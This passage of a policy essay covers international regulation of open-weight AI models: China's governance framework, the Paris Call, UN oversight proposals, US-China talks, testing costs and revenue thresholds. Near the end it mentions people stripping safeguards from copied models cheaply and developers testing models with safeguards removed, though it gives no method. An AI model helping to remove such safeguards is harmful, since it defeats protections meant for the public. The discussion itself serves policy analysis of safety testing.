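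China's regulation of open-source models may be changing. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, covers agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were not legally binding, and the penalties Mills reported were for labelling violations. A binding Chinese rule requiring tests before an open release would do more for safety abroad than most foreign laws could, because it would apply before anyone could copy the weights.

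### Agreements between governments

If each government fears that strict rules will only help its rivals, governments may need to act together. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 is a modest start. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside tests "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even the signatories can therefore still gain by skimping on safety.

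Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Uuk described two narrower plans: a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, and a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for a body to monitor AI safety. The US government has resisted international rules, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

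American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement set a standard for commercial models.

The United States and China would both like Chinese developers to end their price war and stop selling at a loss, but that is a weak reason to agree on a safety standard, which would hardly raise prices. If testing a model cost $20 million and its developer sold 200 trillion tokens, testing would add 10 cents per million tokens, compared with the $4.40 that Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2. Constant monitoring, like the system that adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, would raise prices more, but no one can impose it on people who run a downloaded model.

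The American and Chinese governments have a stronger shared interest in preventing cyberattacks, since criminals can use a free Chinese model against Chinese banks as easily as against American ones. But each government would still want proof that the other was running the agreed tests.

### What common rules would cost

A developer can respond to strict rules by leaving the market. Meta did not license its Llama 4 models to companies based in the EU. A Chinese developer could do the same, and European companies would then have to give up the model or take on the developer's duties. Giving up a cheap model can be expensive. Huxiu reported that Floxy, an Estonian company, had cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3.

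Fixed compliance costs favor large firms. If the duties cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1.8% of Z.ai's revenue but only 0.02% of OpenAI's. The safety chapter of the EU's code was written on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Most start-ups would therefore avoid the burden.

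Exempting small firms can undermine a uniform safety requirement, however, because a developer of cheap models may have little revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its most extensive requirements to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic earn well over that amount, while Z.ai earns well under it. A threshold based on what a model can do would treat all three companies alike.

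Copied weights are the hardest problem for any of these rules. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Someone who spends $4,000 on stripping a model's safeguards can rent about 2,000 hours of chip time, less than a thousandth of the amount needed to count as the provider of a new model under the one-third test in the example above. Regulators cannot police every copy, but they can require the original developer to test, before release, how dangerous the model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss.
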